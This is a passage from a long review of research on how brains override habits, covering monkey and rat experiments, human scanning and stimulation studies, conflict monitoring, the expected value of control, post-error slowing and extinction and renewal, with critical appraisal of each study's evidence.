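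After receiving the drug, one monkey failed to complete 67% of its sessions and the other 70%. After receiving an inactive solution, they failed to complete 8% and 17%. With the drug, both monkeys more often looked away from the central point too early. When they looked to one of the two sides at the end of the wait, they chose the correct side more than 99% of the time, so they had not forgotten where the cue was. Oguchi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys had become worse at holding back impulsive eye movements.

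The monkeys may also have lost interest. They refused more often to begin a trial, and their performance typically collapsed more than an hour after the drug, in a long session with small rewards. Before the virus injections, the drug had not reliably increased the number of unfinished sessions, so silencing the neurons probably caused the change. It's less certain that the neurons contributed inhibition. An early glance is also an impulse, not a habit the monkeys had learned.

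### A disrupted signal in the striatum

Researchers need recordings to see what happens in the fraction of a second when an animal overrides an automatic response, because a drug that silences neurons does so for hours. In *Fast and slow contributions to decision making in corticostriatal circuits*, Balewski, Knudsen and Wallis (2022) found a brief, rapid signal in the caudate that predicted which option an animal would choose. In October 2026, Thomas Elston and Joni Wallis published a study in *Neuron* of what happens to activity in the striatum when the first choice is wrong.

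*The Brain's Tug-of-War Between Impulse and Self-Control* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes an experiment by Elston and Wallis in which two monkeys chose between options that gave different amounts of apple juice. The best option in one context was the worst in another. The monkeys knew which context they were in and how to respond, but they often began with the option that would have been best in the other context. They corrected themselves only some of the time, so Elston and Wallis could compare recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum when the monkeys did and didn't correct themselves.

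Elston and Wallis found that when the monkeys overrode their first response, the pattern of activity in the striatum that normally drives the automatic response broke down. Elston describes the orbitofrontal cortex as having "jammed" the striatum. The total amount of activity there was the same whether or not the monkeys overrode their first response, although many researchers had expected the brain to stop an automatic response by reducing it.

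An invented example shows how a signal can disappear without a drop in activity. Suppose one group of striatal neurons fires more for option A and another fires more for option B. The numbers are spikes per second.

| What happens | A neurons | B neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic response to A goes ahead | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| The brain turns down all activity | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| The brain disrupts the pattern | 20 | 20 | 40 |

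If the brain reduces all the activity by the same proportion, the signal is weaker but still favours A by three to one. If it disrupts the pattern instead, the total stays at 40 but the activity no longer favours either option. In a real brain, the disruption might affect both the timing of the spikes and the number each group produces.

The word "jammed" implies that the orbitofrontal cortex causes the disruption, which recordings can't establish. A third region might influence both areas. The pattern might also break down because the monkey has already begun to change its choice, since a monkey that switches from A to B must at some point stop representing A.

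It is also unclear whether the monkeys were overriding habits. Their first choices followed what each option was worth in the other context, and they wanted the juice throughout. They may have been pursuing the right goal using the wrong values, as a driver might look for the petrol cap on the side where it was on her old car. The behaviour was automatic and went against what the monkeys knew, but we can't call it a habit without a devaluation test.

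*Frontostriatal dynamics of cognitive control*, a preprint from March 2025, reports a similar pattern in macaques. When the animals chose automatically, researchers could read the chosen option from the activity of the prefrontal cortex and the striatum at the same time. When the animals deliberated, the prefrontal cortex represented one option after another, but researchers could read neither option from the striatum. Meanwhile, activity in the two areas became more synchronised in the alpha band (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second). The preprint and the *Neuron* study may draw on the same recordings, so their results may not be independent.

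If the preprint is right, its findings are hard to reconcile with a simple version of biased competition, in which support for a goal lets the weaker response overtake the habit. We would then expect the striatum to switch from representing the habit to representing the weaker response. An interval in which it represents neither looks more like the brain delaying the decision. But the researchers may have missed the signal because they recorded too few of the neurons that carry it, or the competition may take place elsewhere in the brain.

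Stimulation could show whether the synchronised rhythm helps to hold back a habit. In the grant proposal *Frontostriatal Dynamics During Decision-Making*, Wallis plans to stimulate the brain in time with its own activity to test whether the orbitofrontal cortex uses the alpha rhythm to inhibit the caudate. If disturbing the rhythm made monkeys worse at correcting their first choices, the case for this kind of inhibition would be much stronger.

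### Scanning people as they switch

Human experiments provide better evidence of habit than these monkey studies but measure the brain much more crudely. Michiels and colleagues recruited 33 people for a scanning experiment and analysed data from 28 of them. Participants saw a cookie in one of four colours and chose which of two aliens to feed. The right choice earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the wrong one earned a coin worth 5. Over three days of training, two of the cookies appeared three and a half times as often as the other two.

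On the third day, the experimenters told participants in the scanner that gold, for example, was now worth nothing. When participants saw a cookie that used to lead to gold, their best choice was now the other alien, which gave a 5-point coin. They had 600 milliseconds to respond. Switching away from the old response made them slower and less accurate, especially when that response was highly practised.

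However, highly practised responses were also faster to begin with, which can inflate the switch cost. Suppose someone takes 400 milliseconds to make a highly practised response, 440 to make a less practised one, and 480 to switch in either case. The switch cost is 80 milliseconds for the first and 40 for the second, even though the stronger habit did not slow the switch itself. Michiels and colleagues argue that losing an advantage gained through practice is enough to demonstrate a habit. They acknowledge that animal researchers use a stricter criterion, by which extra training must leave the animal worse off than less training would.

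The scans from the training blocks match the division in rats fairly well. The rear of the putamen was more active during highly practised responses, though this difference appeared only in an analysis restricted to the striatum. The caudate, the orbitofrontal cortex and the outer part of the prefrontal cortex were more active during less practised responses.

Premotor and motor areas were more active when people switched away from a highly practised response than from a less practised one. Activity in the left premotor cortex was related to the switch cost and coupled with activity in the left putamen. But the researchers found no extra activity in the striatum itself, and they suggest that long practice may have moved control of the response from the basal ganglia to connections within the cortex. Elston and Wallis's results raise another possibility, that the signal in the striatum lost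 its organisation while total activity stayed the same. A brain scan could easily miss such a change because it measures roughly how active a region is.

Michiels and colleagues also tested whether brain activity during training predicted who would struggle later. People with more activity in the rear of the left putamen had larger switch costs (*r* = 0.48, *p* = .01), and people with more activity in the left orbitofrontal cortex had smaller ones (*r* = −0.38, *p* = .04). These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers tested more than 25 regions, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With 25 independent tests at the usual threshold of .05, chance would produce 1.25 significant results on average. Neither correlation was significant when the researchers used response times after devaluation without subtracting each person's speed during training.

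A *drift diffusion model* of the decisions had a similar weakness. In this model, evidence accumulates at a certain rate until it reaches a threshold, and seeing the stimulus and moving the finger take some extra time. The model reproduced people's choices and response times well, but other combinations of rate, threshold and extra time fit them well too. We therefore can't use it to determine whether practice makes evidence accumulate faster, lowers the threshold or shortens the other steps.

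Michiels and colleagues mostly studied successful switches, whereas Watson and colleagues found premotor activity during slips. Watson's team had also expected to find activity in the rear of the putamen, but activity there did not clearly differ between slips and presses for fruit that had kept its value.

These were probably not strong habits. Training consisted of 144 trials in a single session, and the typical participant slipped on only 5 of 72 opportunities. Only 16 of the 23 participants made at least four slips, the minimum for this analysis. Slips were also slower than correct responses for valued fruit, which is odd if people slip because they respond before they can evaluate the outcome. Perhaps they had started to hold the response back but failed to stop it.

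Some of the activity that Watson and colleagues attribute to conflict could also reflect withholding any movement, habitual or not. On most trials with a devalued fruit, people correctly pressed nothing, and the researchers compared these trials with ones where people pressed a key. The comparison with slips avoids this problem because people pressed a key in both cases. The outer orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, were still more active, so withholding a movement can't fully explain the activity.

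The evidence on the caudate is clearer. The caudate was more active when some fruits had lost their value, and people had to consider which fruit they would get, than in blocks where every fruit was worth collecting and they could rely on the learned key. People pressed the correct key in both cases. Those with more caudate activity during training also adapted better in the test, in an analysis that excluded two people who had slipped 40 and 47 times.

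### Stimulating the premotor cortex

The premotor cortex was active in both scanning experiments, but this could be because it produces the habit, helps to replace it, or prepares both responses at once. Michiels and colleagues tried to find out which by stimulating it in a second experiment with 26 participants, and analysed data from 25 of them. They used a rapid pattern of magnetic pulses that is supposed to reduce activity for a while. Each participant also had a sham session at least a week before or after the real one.

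People were more accurate after real stimulation than after the sham (*p* < .001). Accuracy improved during ordinary training as well as after devaluation, and the stimulation had no reliable effect on speed. If the pulses had weakened a habit, we would expect switching to become easier but practised responses to get worse, or at least no better. Michiels and colleagues suggest that inhibiting the habit circuit made people more deliberate in both phases, but they concede that no single interpretation is secure. More attention or motivation would explain the results equally well.

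They also stimulated only one site, so we can't tell whether the premotor cortex matters more than its neighbours. They had predicted only that stimulation would change accuracy or speed, not in which direction, so a drop in accuracy would also have counted as support. The experiment is causal evidence that stimulation affects performance in this task. To support the article's stronger claim, that the premotor cortex has a causal role in controlling habits, the effect would have to differ between strong and weak habits.

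### Which findings are about causes, and which are about habits?

Ideally, a study of how the brain holds back a habit should intervene in the brain and show that the behaviour is a habit. Few of these studies do both.

| Study | Did researchers alter brain activity? | What was the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, rats | Yes, with lesions | Pressing for a devalued outcome |
| Smith and colleagues, rats | Yes, with light | Running to a devalued drink after long training |
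| Lu and colleagues, mice | Yes, by silencing a region | A default way of searching for pups |
| Lebedeva and colleagues, mice | Yes, with light | Repeating a less rewarding choice |
| Oguchi and colleagues, monkeys | Yes, with a drug | Looking away too early |
| Elston and Wallis, monkeys | No | First choices that suited another context |
| Michiels and colleagues, scans of people | No | Switching away from highly practised responses |
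| Michiels and colleagues, stimulation of people | Yes, but the effect was general | The same |
| Watson and colleagues, people | No | Slips after brief training |

Only the studies in the first two rows combine an intervention with a standard test of habit, and both used rats. They show how to create or remove a habit from outside, but not how an animal restrains one by itself. Elston and Wallis come closest to observing that restraint as it happens, but they used neither an intervention nor a devaluation test.

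Researchers could combine the two approaches by overtraining monkeys until they keep choosing a juice they no longer want, then disturbing the signals from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum at the moment the animals usually correct themselves. If Elston is right, the monkeys should more often fail to correct the habitual choice, the striatum should keep its organised signal for that choice, and choices that don't conflict with a habit should change little.

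## How does the brain know when to step in, and how hard to try?

Habits save effort only if the brain doesn't examine every action before allowing it. But it has to examine some, or nothing would stop the driver from going home without the fish. The brain therefore needs a low-effort way to recognise the few occasions when a habit is about to cause trouble.

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, pointed out that most earlier theories described what control does but not what triggers it. Without an account of the trigger, a theory still relies on a homunculus that "just knows" when to intervene. People can't always tell in advance how much control a task will need. In the Stroop task, for example, words interfere more on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, as if people discover how hard the task is by attempting it.

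### Conflict between responses

Botvinick and colleagues propose that the brain monitors *response conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. If control normally prevents such conflict, then conflict is a sign of too little control. The monitor can detect that two incompatible responses are active, and trigger a stronger task signal, without identifying which response is correct.

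To measure conflict, they borrowed a formula from John Hopfield's 1982 work on neural networks. For two responses that inhibit each other, with activations *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, it comes down to:

conflict ∝ *a*<sub>1</sub> × *a*<sub>2</sub>

Conflict between two responses can be measured by multiplying their activations. Activations of 1 and 0 give a conflict of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. For the same total activation, conflict is greatest when the responses are evenly matched. Botvinick and colleagues added this measure to three published models of laboratory tasks without changing the models' settings. Conflict was higher in the conditions where brain scans and electrical recordings had found more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

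This region is more active when a word conflicts with its ink colour. It is also more active when people have to think of a verb to go with a noun, which brings several possible answers to mind. After people had gone through the same list of nouns several times, the extra activity was no longer detectable, but it returned when they saw new nouns. A conflict monitor should behave this way, because practice makes one answer much stronger than the others.

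The anterior cingulate also responds to errors, so it might detect mistakes rather than conflict. In a 1998 scanning experiment by Carter and colleagues, people watched a series of letters and pressed a target key when X followed A. Because X followed A in 70% of trials, people came to expect X after A and to associate X with the target key. The anterior cingulate was more active when another letter followed A, or when X followed another letter, even if people responded correctly. Errors activated the same area. Botvinick and colleagues explain that people often make errors by responding too early, so the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way.

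### From one trial to the next

If conflict calls for more control, people should handle conflict better just after experiencing it. Gratton, Coles and Donchin found this in 1992 with the *flanker task*, in which people respond to the letter in the middle of a row and ignore the letters on either side. The flanking letters call for the same response as the middle one on compatible trials and the other response on incompatible trials. After an incompatible trial, people were faster on incompatible trials but slower on compatible ones. We would expect both changes if people paid less attention to the flankers after conflict, because flankers slow responses on incompatible trials and speed them up on compatible ones.

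Botvinick and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which conflict on one trial narrowed attention on the next. In an earlier scanning experiment, several of the same researchers had found more anterior cingulate activity on incompatible trials that followed a compatible trial, when control should be weak, than on those that followed an incompatible one. We would expect the opposite if the region were the source of control, so it seems more likely that it monitors conflict.

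However, memory could produce the same behaviour without any change in control. Suppose the only letters are H and S:

| Previous display | Next display | Type of next trial | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSHSS | SSHSS | Incompatible after incompatible | Everything |
| SSHSS | HHSHH | Incompatible after incompatible | Nothing |
| HHHHH | SSHSS | Incompatible after compatible | The middle letter |
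| HHHHH | HHSHH | Incompatible after compatible | The flankers |

When the whole display repeats, people can repeat their last response. If only part of it repeats, that part may remind them of the previous display, which no longer matches. An incompatible display can be an exact repetition only if the previous one was also incompatible, so incompatible trials should be easier after other incompatible trials. For the same reason, compatible trials should be easier after other compatible trials. Memory effects would therefore produce both changes that Gratton and colleagues observed.

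The scanning result doesn't show whether control has increased, because a repeated display should cause less conflict either way. A better experiment would use more letters, so that neither the middle letter nor the flankers repeat from one trial to the next. If an incompatible trial still reduced interference on the next one, memory of the last display could not be the reason. People might still have learned over many trials which response usually goes with which flankers, as Huang and colleagues' participants could learn which key usually went with a word.

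### Preparing for a habit or catching it late

Conflict monitoring has a more basic limitation with everyday slips. It can't detect that someone has forgotten a goal, because it only detects when a habit opposes a goal that is active. If the driver is absorbed in the radio, the route home may be the only response active as she approaches the junction, so there is no conflict to detect. Conflict begins only when something reminds her of the fish, perhaps a mile past the junction.

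In *The variable nature of cognitive control*, Braver gives a similar example of someone who intends to buy groceries on the way home from work. With *proactive control*, she keeps the intention in mind until she has done the shopping, which also stops her from agreeing to a late meeting. With *reactive control*, she puts it aside and relies on a reminder, such as seeing her shopping list on the car seat. In the Stroop task, a proactive participant concentrates on ink colour before each word appears, while a reactive participant recalls the instruction to name the colour only when a conflicting word interferes.

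Proactive control occupies working memory for as long as it lasts, so keeping fish in mind is easy for the last five minutes of work but hardly practical all day. It can also make people less sensitive to unexpected but relevant events. Reactive control leaves them free to think about other things, but it fails if the reminder is too faint or arrives too late.

Braver predicts that proactive control involves sustained activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex before a difficult event, while reactive control involves a brief burst afterwards. He and Burgess tested this with a task in which people memorised some items on each trial, then decided whether a test item was among them. Sometimes the test item was absent from the current set but had appeared recently, which made it misleadingly familiar. When such items were rare, prefrontal activity rose after they appeared. When they were common,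 activity in neighbouring areas rose on every kind of trial while people were still waiting for the test item. People therefore seem to prepare more when they expect difficulty.

The distinction may not apply equally well to all tasks. A catalogue of cognitive processes, HED's *inhibitory control and conflict monitoring*, notes that the distinction depends on a family of experiments like Carter and colleagues' letter task. That task separates the two approaches neatly, because people who prepare to press the target key as soon as A appears will struggle when another letter follows, while those who wait for X before recalling the previous letter will struggle when that letter wasn't A. The driver may well do some of both, and Braver himself thinks that people probably need a mixture.

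### The expected value of control

Conflict can indicate that more control would help, but not whether the result would be worth the effort. In 2013, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the brain weighs the two against each other. In their theory, which *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* summarises, a control signal has an identity (what it supports) and an intensity (how strongly it does so). The expected value of control (EVC) at a given intensity is:

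EVC(intensity) = Σ [P(outcome | intensity) × value(outcome)] − cost(intensity)

For each intensity of a control signal, the brain multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its value, adds up the results and subtracts a penalty for exerting control, which rises with intensity. It then chooses the signal with the highest expected value.

Suppose the driver assigns a value of 10 to getting to the fish store and 2 to going straight home. These numbers are invented, as are the probabilities and costs below.

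| Intensity of control | Chance of reaching the store | Expected payoff | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Moderate control is best. High control makes her more likely to take the turning, but it adds only 1.2 to the expected payoff and subtracts 3 for the extra effort. Even at the best intensity, she would still drive home without the fish one evening in five.

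The best intensity of control depends on the value of the outcome. If she has guests coming and values the fish at 30, high control is best, with an expected value of 23.6 against 22.4 for moderate control. If she already has food at home and values the fish at only 4, low control is best, at 2.1 against 1.6. Her habit of taking the home route might be equally strong on all three evenings.

Shenhav and colleagues also give the upper part of the anterior cingulate a central role. Conflict is often a sign that control would be worthwhile, so greater activity there during conflict is consistent with both theories. The calculation doesn't depend on this location, and the brain might carry it out somewhere else.

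### Why control has a cost

The theory has to include a cost of control, because otherwise the best choice would always be the intensity that gave the best outcome. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw emphasize the energy used by firing neurons less than *opportunity cost*, the value of whatever else a person could have done with the same resources. Working memory and attention can serve only a few purposes at once. If the driver spends the journey reminding herself about the fish, she can't use that time to plan tomorrow's meeting. Researchers can measure this cost by finding out how much they have to pay people to choose a demanding task over an easy one.

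Working out the exact costs and benefits could itself take more effort than it saves. The brain would then need to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on without end. Boureau and colleagues suggest that it relies on a rough estimate instead:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

*Controllability* is how much better the outcome is when a person chooses carefully than when she chooses at random. If both roads pass a fish store, controllability is low and she has little reason to override the habit. The average reward is what a person usually gains in the same amount of time, which approximates the opportunity cost of control. Control should therefore be less attractive when there are many other rewarding things to do.

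The brain could learn both quantities from experience without solving the full problem each time. But Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that the average reward treats a resource as either fully occupied or free, so it doesn't apply directly to decisions about how much of the resource to use. It might explain when the brain steps in, but it doesn't provide the three different costs in the driver's example.

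### Does a second system interrupt the habit?

In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Andreas Eder and David Dignath compare the expected value of control (EVC) theory with a *default-interventionist* account, in which one system produces habits by default and a second, goal-directed system intervenes when a habit becomes inappropriate. They object that this account doesn't explain what triggers the second system. In the EVC theory, a single system continually estimates what control is worth and applies it to varying degrees.

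Much of their evidence comes from *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*. People learn that a symbol goes with a particular drink, and separately that pressing a certain key earns it. When the symbol appears later, they press the key more often, although they never practised pressing it in response to the symbol.

Eder and Dignath ran two such experiments with red and yellow lemonade and then made one of the drinks taste bad. When participants had to drink what they had earned after each block of trials, the symbol for the bad lemonade no longer made them press its key more. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the symbol had no effect in the first block after the taste changed, but the effect returned in the second. According to the EVC theory, an unpleasant drink matters less when it comes later, so preventing it justifies less effort.

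The theory can also explain why smaller losses of value often make no difference. In another experiment, smoking a cigarette reduced people's craving, but a symbol for cigarettes still made them work harder to earn one. Eder and Dignath suggest that the cigarettes had not lost enough value to justify the effort of control. In an experiment with invented currencies, making a currency worthless weakened the influence of its symbol, but doubling its value did not strengthen it. This would fit if people were suppressing an automatic tendency, because only the loss gave them a reason to do so. If the symbol had guided people by the currency's current value, doubling that value should have mattered too.

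These explanations came after the results, as Eder and Dignath acknowledge, and nobody independently measured how much effort control required. If researchers were free to choose that amount afterwards, the explanations could fit almost any result. They do make a testable prediction, which is that a demanding enough task should restore the symbol's influence even after the outcome has lost all its value.

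Their objection to the default-interventionist account is also less decisive than it seems, because one could add a rule that the second system intervenes whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The two accounts would then differ mainly over whether there are separate systems and whether control is a matter of degree. The EVC theory does not yet explain how the brain learns the probabilities and values in the formula. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to well-practised habits, because people had never practised pressing the key in response to the symbol.

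### Paying people to override traffic lights

If control depends on its expected value, rewards should help people override even an old habit. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, tested this with a habit people already had before the experiment, stopping at red and going at green.

In the first experiment, 50 students pressed a key for one colour of traffic light and held back for the other, and later the colours swapped roles. Each light appeared for only 400 milliseconds, and most called for a key press. Students who saw red and green lights held back more accurately when red meant stop than when green did (*p* = .002). For students who saw blue and purple lights, the swap made no reliable difference. In later experiments, students who received no special feedback correctly held back on 64% of trials for green and 74% for purple, so the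 familiar association between green and "go" had made green harder to resist than a colour not used in traffic lights.

In the second experiment, everyone in the red and green groups began with the familiar rule. Halfway through, the experimenter showed some of the students a percentage score for their performance and then reversed the colours. The score had no detectable effect on how well they held back for green, the main measure, but it did protect their accuracy in pressing for red.

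In the third experiment, students in the feedback group received the same kind of score and a surprise five-dollar bonus. After the reversal, their accuracy in holding back fell less than that of students who received neither (*p* = .005). Ceceli and colleagues conclude that the score and bonus together broke the habit. The feedback group's remaining drop was no longer statistically significant, but it came close (*p* = .067), so the habit may well have kept some influence.

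The result suggests that motivation can help people override a well-learned response, but it is a poor test of the EVC formula. The experimenter gave the students the money before the colours changed and said they had earned it by their performance so far. Holding back for green earned them nothing more. The bonus could have increased the expected payoff only if the students hoped for another one, and it might instead have made them feel obliged to try harder.

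No group received money without a score, so we can't tell whether the score contributed anything. Ceceli and colleagues also tested the score alone and the score with money in separate experiments, with 25 people in each group. The effect was significant in one experiment but not in the other, which is only weak evidence that the money made the difference.

### Detecting conflict without controlling the response

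Detecting conflict is useful only if control takes effect before the person responds. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this timing in 36 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 37 without it. People with OCD often recognise that a compulsion, such as repeated washing, is irrational but still feel driven to carry it out.

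Participants learned by trial and error whether to press a left key, press a right key or do nothing in response to each of eight gem-shaped cues. Half of the cues offered a chance to win, and half carried a risk of loss. People tend to act when they might win and hold back when they might lose, a tendency called *Pavlovian bias*. It conflicts with the task when people must hold back to win or act to avoid a loss. In a model of the participants' choices, this bias appeared stronger in the OCD group.

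Pang and colleagues recorded *theta activity*, a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second, over the middle of the frontal cortex. Many researchers treat an increase in this rhythm as a sign that the brain has detected conflict. Both groups showed this increase when they responded correctly to conflicting cues. Its timing differed reliably between the groups, but its size did not.

| | People without OCD | People with OCD |
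|---|---|---|
| Extra theta activity after the cue | 400–650 ms | 424–800 ms |
| Average response time | 679 ms | 700 ms |
| Extra theta activity before the response | From 550 to 126 ms before | None that was reliable |

In people without OCD, the increase ended before the average response. In people with OCD, it overlapped with the response, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the control signal came too late to influence the choice effectively. However, the increase began only 24 milliseconds later than in people without OCD. The larger difference is that it lasted longer, and the statistical method they used to find these periods isn't designed to locate exactly when they begin and end. The analysis also included only correct responses, so anything unusual about the signal had not caused an error on those trials. The missing increase before the response is better evidence, because the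 difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for response times.

During conflict, the rhythm over the middle of the frontal cortex became more synchronised with the rhythm over the lateral prefrontal cortex in people with and without OCD. Only people without OCD showed a reliable increase in synchrony with motor areas that were not producing the response. This fits the idea that people with OCD detect the conflict but don't reliably pass the signal on to the areas that control movement. However, the evidence is correlational, and only the people with OCD were taking medication during the experiment.

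Theta activity may not be a pure measure of conflict either. *Striatal BOLD and midfrontal theta power express motivation for action* (Algermissen, Swart and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of task and linked theta to the motivation to act. This motivation can't easily explain the whole increase in theta in Pang and colleagues' experiment, because conflicting cues required action as often as non-conflicting ones.

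Pang and colleagues suggest their results may explain why people with OCD struggle to inhibit habitual responses, but they didn't test a trained habit. The participants had to overcome a general tendency to pursue rewards and avoid losses while they were still learning what each cue required. Somebody who has washed her hands thousands of times after touching a door handle has practised one response to one cue, and her control signal might have quite different timing.

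## Does overriding a habit change the habit?

A driver who pays more attention at a junction after making a mistake there has recalibrated her control, but her old habit may be unchanged. To recalibrate the habit itself, she has to change what the junction prompts her to do. People can adjust control within seconds of a mistake, but a learned link between a situation and a response usually takes much longer to change and may never disappear completely.

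### Slowing down after an error

People tend to respond more slowly just after making a mistake, which psychologists call *post-error slowing*. *Post-error slowing in sequential action* describes two kinds of explanation. The first, which follows from Botvinick and colleagues' theory, is that the conflict accompanying an error leads people to wait for more evidence before they next respond, which should make them slower but more accurate. The second is that people process the next stimulus less well after an error, perhaps because the mistake has distracted them.

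Accuracy often stays the same or even falls after an error, although greater caution should improve it. *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments* cites work by Dutilh and colleagues, who analysed response times with a drift diffusion model and attributed slowing after errors mainly to caution. Such models assume that a response time shows how long someone needed to reach a decision, but a person may have an answer ready and wait before giving it.

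Adkins, Zhang and Lee took away this choice in *People are more error-prone after committing an error* (2024). Their participants learned which of four keys went with each of four symbols and had to press a key two seconds after each trial began. The symbol appeared at a random moment during those two seconds, so the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare, much as Hardwick and colleagues did with their tones.

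In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, people with more than a second to prepare were less accurate after an error than after a correct response. Adkins and colleagues used a simple model to find out why. If *T* is the time a person needs to prepare the correct response, the probability of a correct response after time *t* is:

P(correct at *t*) = β × P(*T* < *t*) + α × P(*T* ≥ *t*)

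Here α is the chance of guessing correctly before the response is ready, and β is the chance of making the correct response once it is ready. Adkins and colleagues found that β fell after an error, but they found no reliable change in *T*. If an error had slowed people's thinking, *T* would have increased, and extra time would have solved the problem. The drop in β was largest in their third experiment, in which each trial immediately followed the last. There β was 0.96 after a correct response and 0.91 after an error, so slips rose from about 4% to about 9% of prepared responses. People tended to repeat the mistake they had just made.

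This impairment after an error counts against the idea that errors simply make people more careful. But participants couldn't slow down in this task, so the results don't show whether slowing down helps when people are able to. Adkins and colleagues suggest that people slow down to compensate for the impairment. The first error also may not have caused the second, because a lapse of attention lasting two trials could have caused both.

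A brief distraction doesn't seem to be enough to explain the impairment, since people were still less accurate after an error when the experimenters left two seconds between trials. In *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors*, however, Murphy, van Moort and Nieuwenhuis (2016) used long intervals and found that people slowed down more and were more likely to get the next trial right when their pupils widened more after an error. Wider pupils are a sign that something has caught a person's attention. Noticing a mistake may therefore interrupt performance at first and improve it later, at least when people can choose when to respond.

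This kind of adjustment could help the driver at the next few junctions, but it needn't affect her habit. Her mistake may even have strengthened the habit slightly, because she has again responded to the same junction by taking the old route.

### Why extinction is not erasure

To change the learned link itself, an experimenter can withhold the reward for a response until the animal stops making it, a procedure called *extinction*. This differs from overriding a habit because the animal makes the response and gets no reward, while a person who overrides a habit does something else. But extinction has given researchers the best evidence of what remains of a learned response after it stops.

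Bouton describes how an extinguished response can come back:

- In *spontaneous recovery*, it returns after time has passed.
- In *reinstatement*, it returns after the animal receives the reward without having to do anything for it.
- In *renewal*, it returns when the animal's surroundings change.

A response can return after extinction without new training, which suggests that extinction does not erase what the animal learned. When experimenters punish a response with electric shocks to suppress it, the response can also return after a delay, a free reward or a change of surroundings.

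Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, studied renewal in 32 rats. The rats learned to press a lever for food pellets over five daily half-hour sessions. The researchers then ran four extinction sessions, in which the lever stayed in place but no longer produced pellets. They used two sets of boxes that differed in smell, floor and walls. Half of the rats had their extinction sessions in the box where they had learned to press, and the other half had them in the other box. Finally, every rat spent ten minutes in each box, still without pellets.

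Rats that had learned to press in box A and stopped pressing in box B pressed more than ten times as often when they returned to A. Rats that had both learned and stopped in A also pressed 67.2% more in B, where pressing had never earned them anything, so the increase does not seem to depend on the box reminding them of food. Every rat in both groups pressed more outside the box where extinction had taken place.

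Later experiments in the same paper varied the procedure. Each row of the table describes 16 rats.

| Learned in | Extinction in | Also tested in | Rats that pressed more there than in the extinction box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, 4 sessions | A | 16 |
| A | A, 4 sessions | B | 16 |
| A | A, 4 sessions (repeat) | B | 13 |
| A | A, 12 sessions | B | 14 |
| A | B, 4 sessions | C | 15 |

Tripling the number of extinction sessions made the rats press less overall but did not detectably weaken renewal. Bouton and colleagues also tried to break the connection between box A and food by putting rats there many times without the lever. These rats pressed just as readily when the lever came back. The results suggest that a rat learns that pressing doesn't produce food in a particular place, and that this knowledge affects its behavior less elsewhere.

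These rats had only a few days of practice, and nobody tested whether they still pressed for a devalued outcome, so their pressing may not have been habitual. Bouton reports later experiments with Steinfeld to fill this gap. They gave some rats enough training to form a habit, devalued the pellets and extinguished the pressing in a second box. Back in the first box, the rats pressed the lever again even though they no longer wanted the pellets, which suggests that the pressing was again habitual. They also resumed pressing in a third box, but there devaluation reduced it, as it would a goal-directed action.

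Both the habit and its extinction therefore depended on the surroundings. A person who stops snacking while staying with friends may find the habit returns in full only when she gets back to her own kitchen. According to Bouton, the relevant context may also include internal states such as stress, hunger and the effects of a drug, as well as the passage of time. Someone who has practised overriding a habit only when calm could relapse under stress for the same reason a rat relapses in a different box.

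A reminder of extinction can limit the return of old learning. In *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, students learned to predict outcomes, and their old predictions returned less strongly in a new context if a cue from the extinction phase was present. This worked when the cue had appeared on every extinction trial, but not when it had appeared on 75% of them. The students were making predictions, not overcoming a habit, so it is uncertain whether a similar reminder could protect a new routine.

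Relapse is also easier outside the laboratory. The rats got no food when they started pressing again, so they would eventually have stopped. But as Bouton and colleagues point out, a smoker who relapses gets the effect of the cigarette, which can retrain the old response.

### Four ways to change a habit

In *What is habit and how can it be used*, Gardner (2024) highlights different ways of disrupting a habit and what each implies for stopping the behaviour permanently. Suppose a man eats biscuits whenever he sees the jar in his kitchen.

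He could *remove the cue* by staying out of the kitchen in the afternoon. The jar then can't trigger the habit, but he doesn't learn to do anything else when he sees it, so he will probably want a biscuit the next time he walks in. If he throws the biscuits away instead, the kitchen may still trigger the urge to snack, but he can't act on it.

He could *attach a new response* to the cue by drinking a glass of water whenever he sees the jar. In theory, only this kind of substitution changes the underlying link, according to Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026) in *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*. Avoiding the cue, resisting the impulse and limiting access to the food stop the behaviour without directly replacing the habit. But a new response may override the old one without removing it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, rats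 that had followed a new route for weeks returned to an old one when the researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex.

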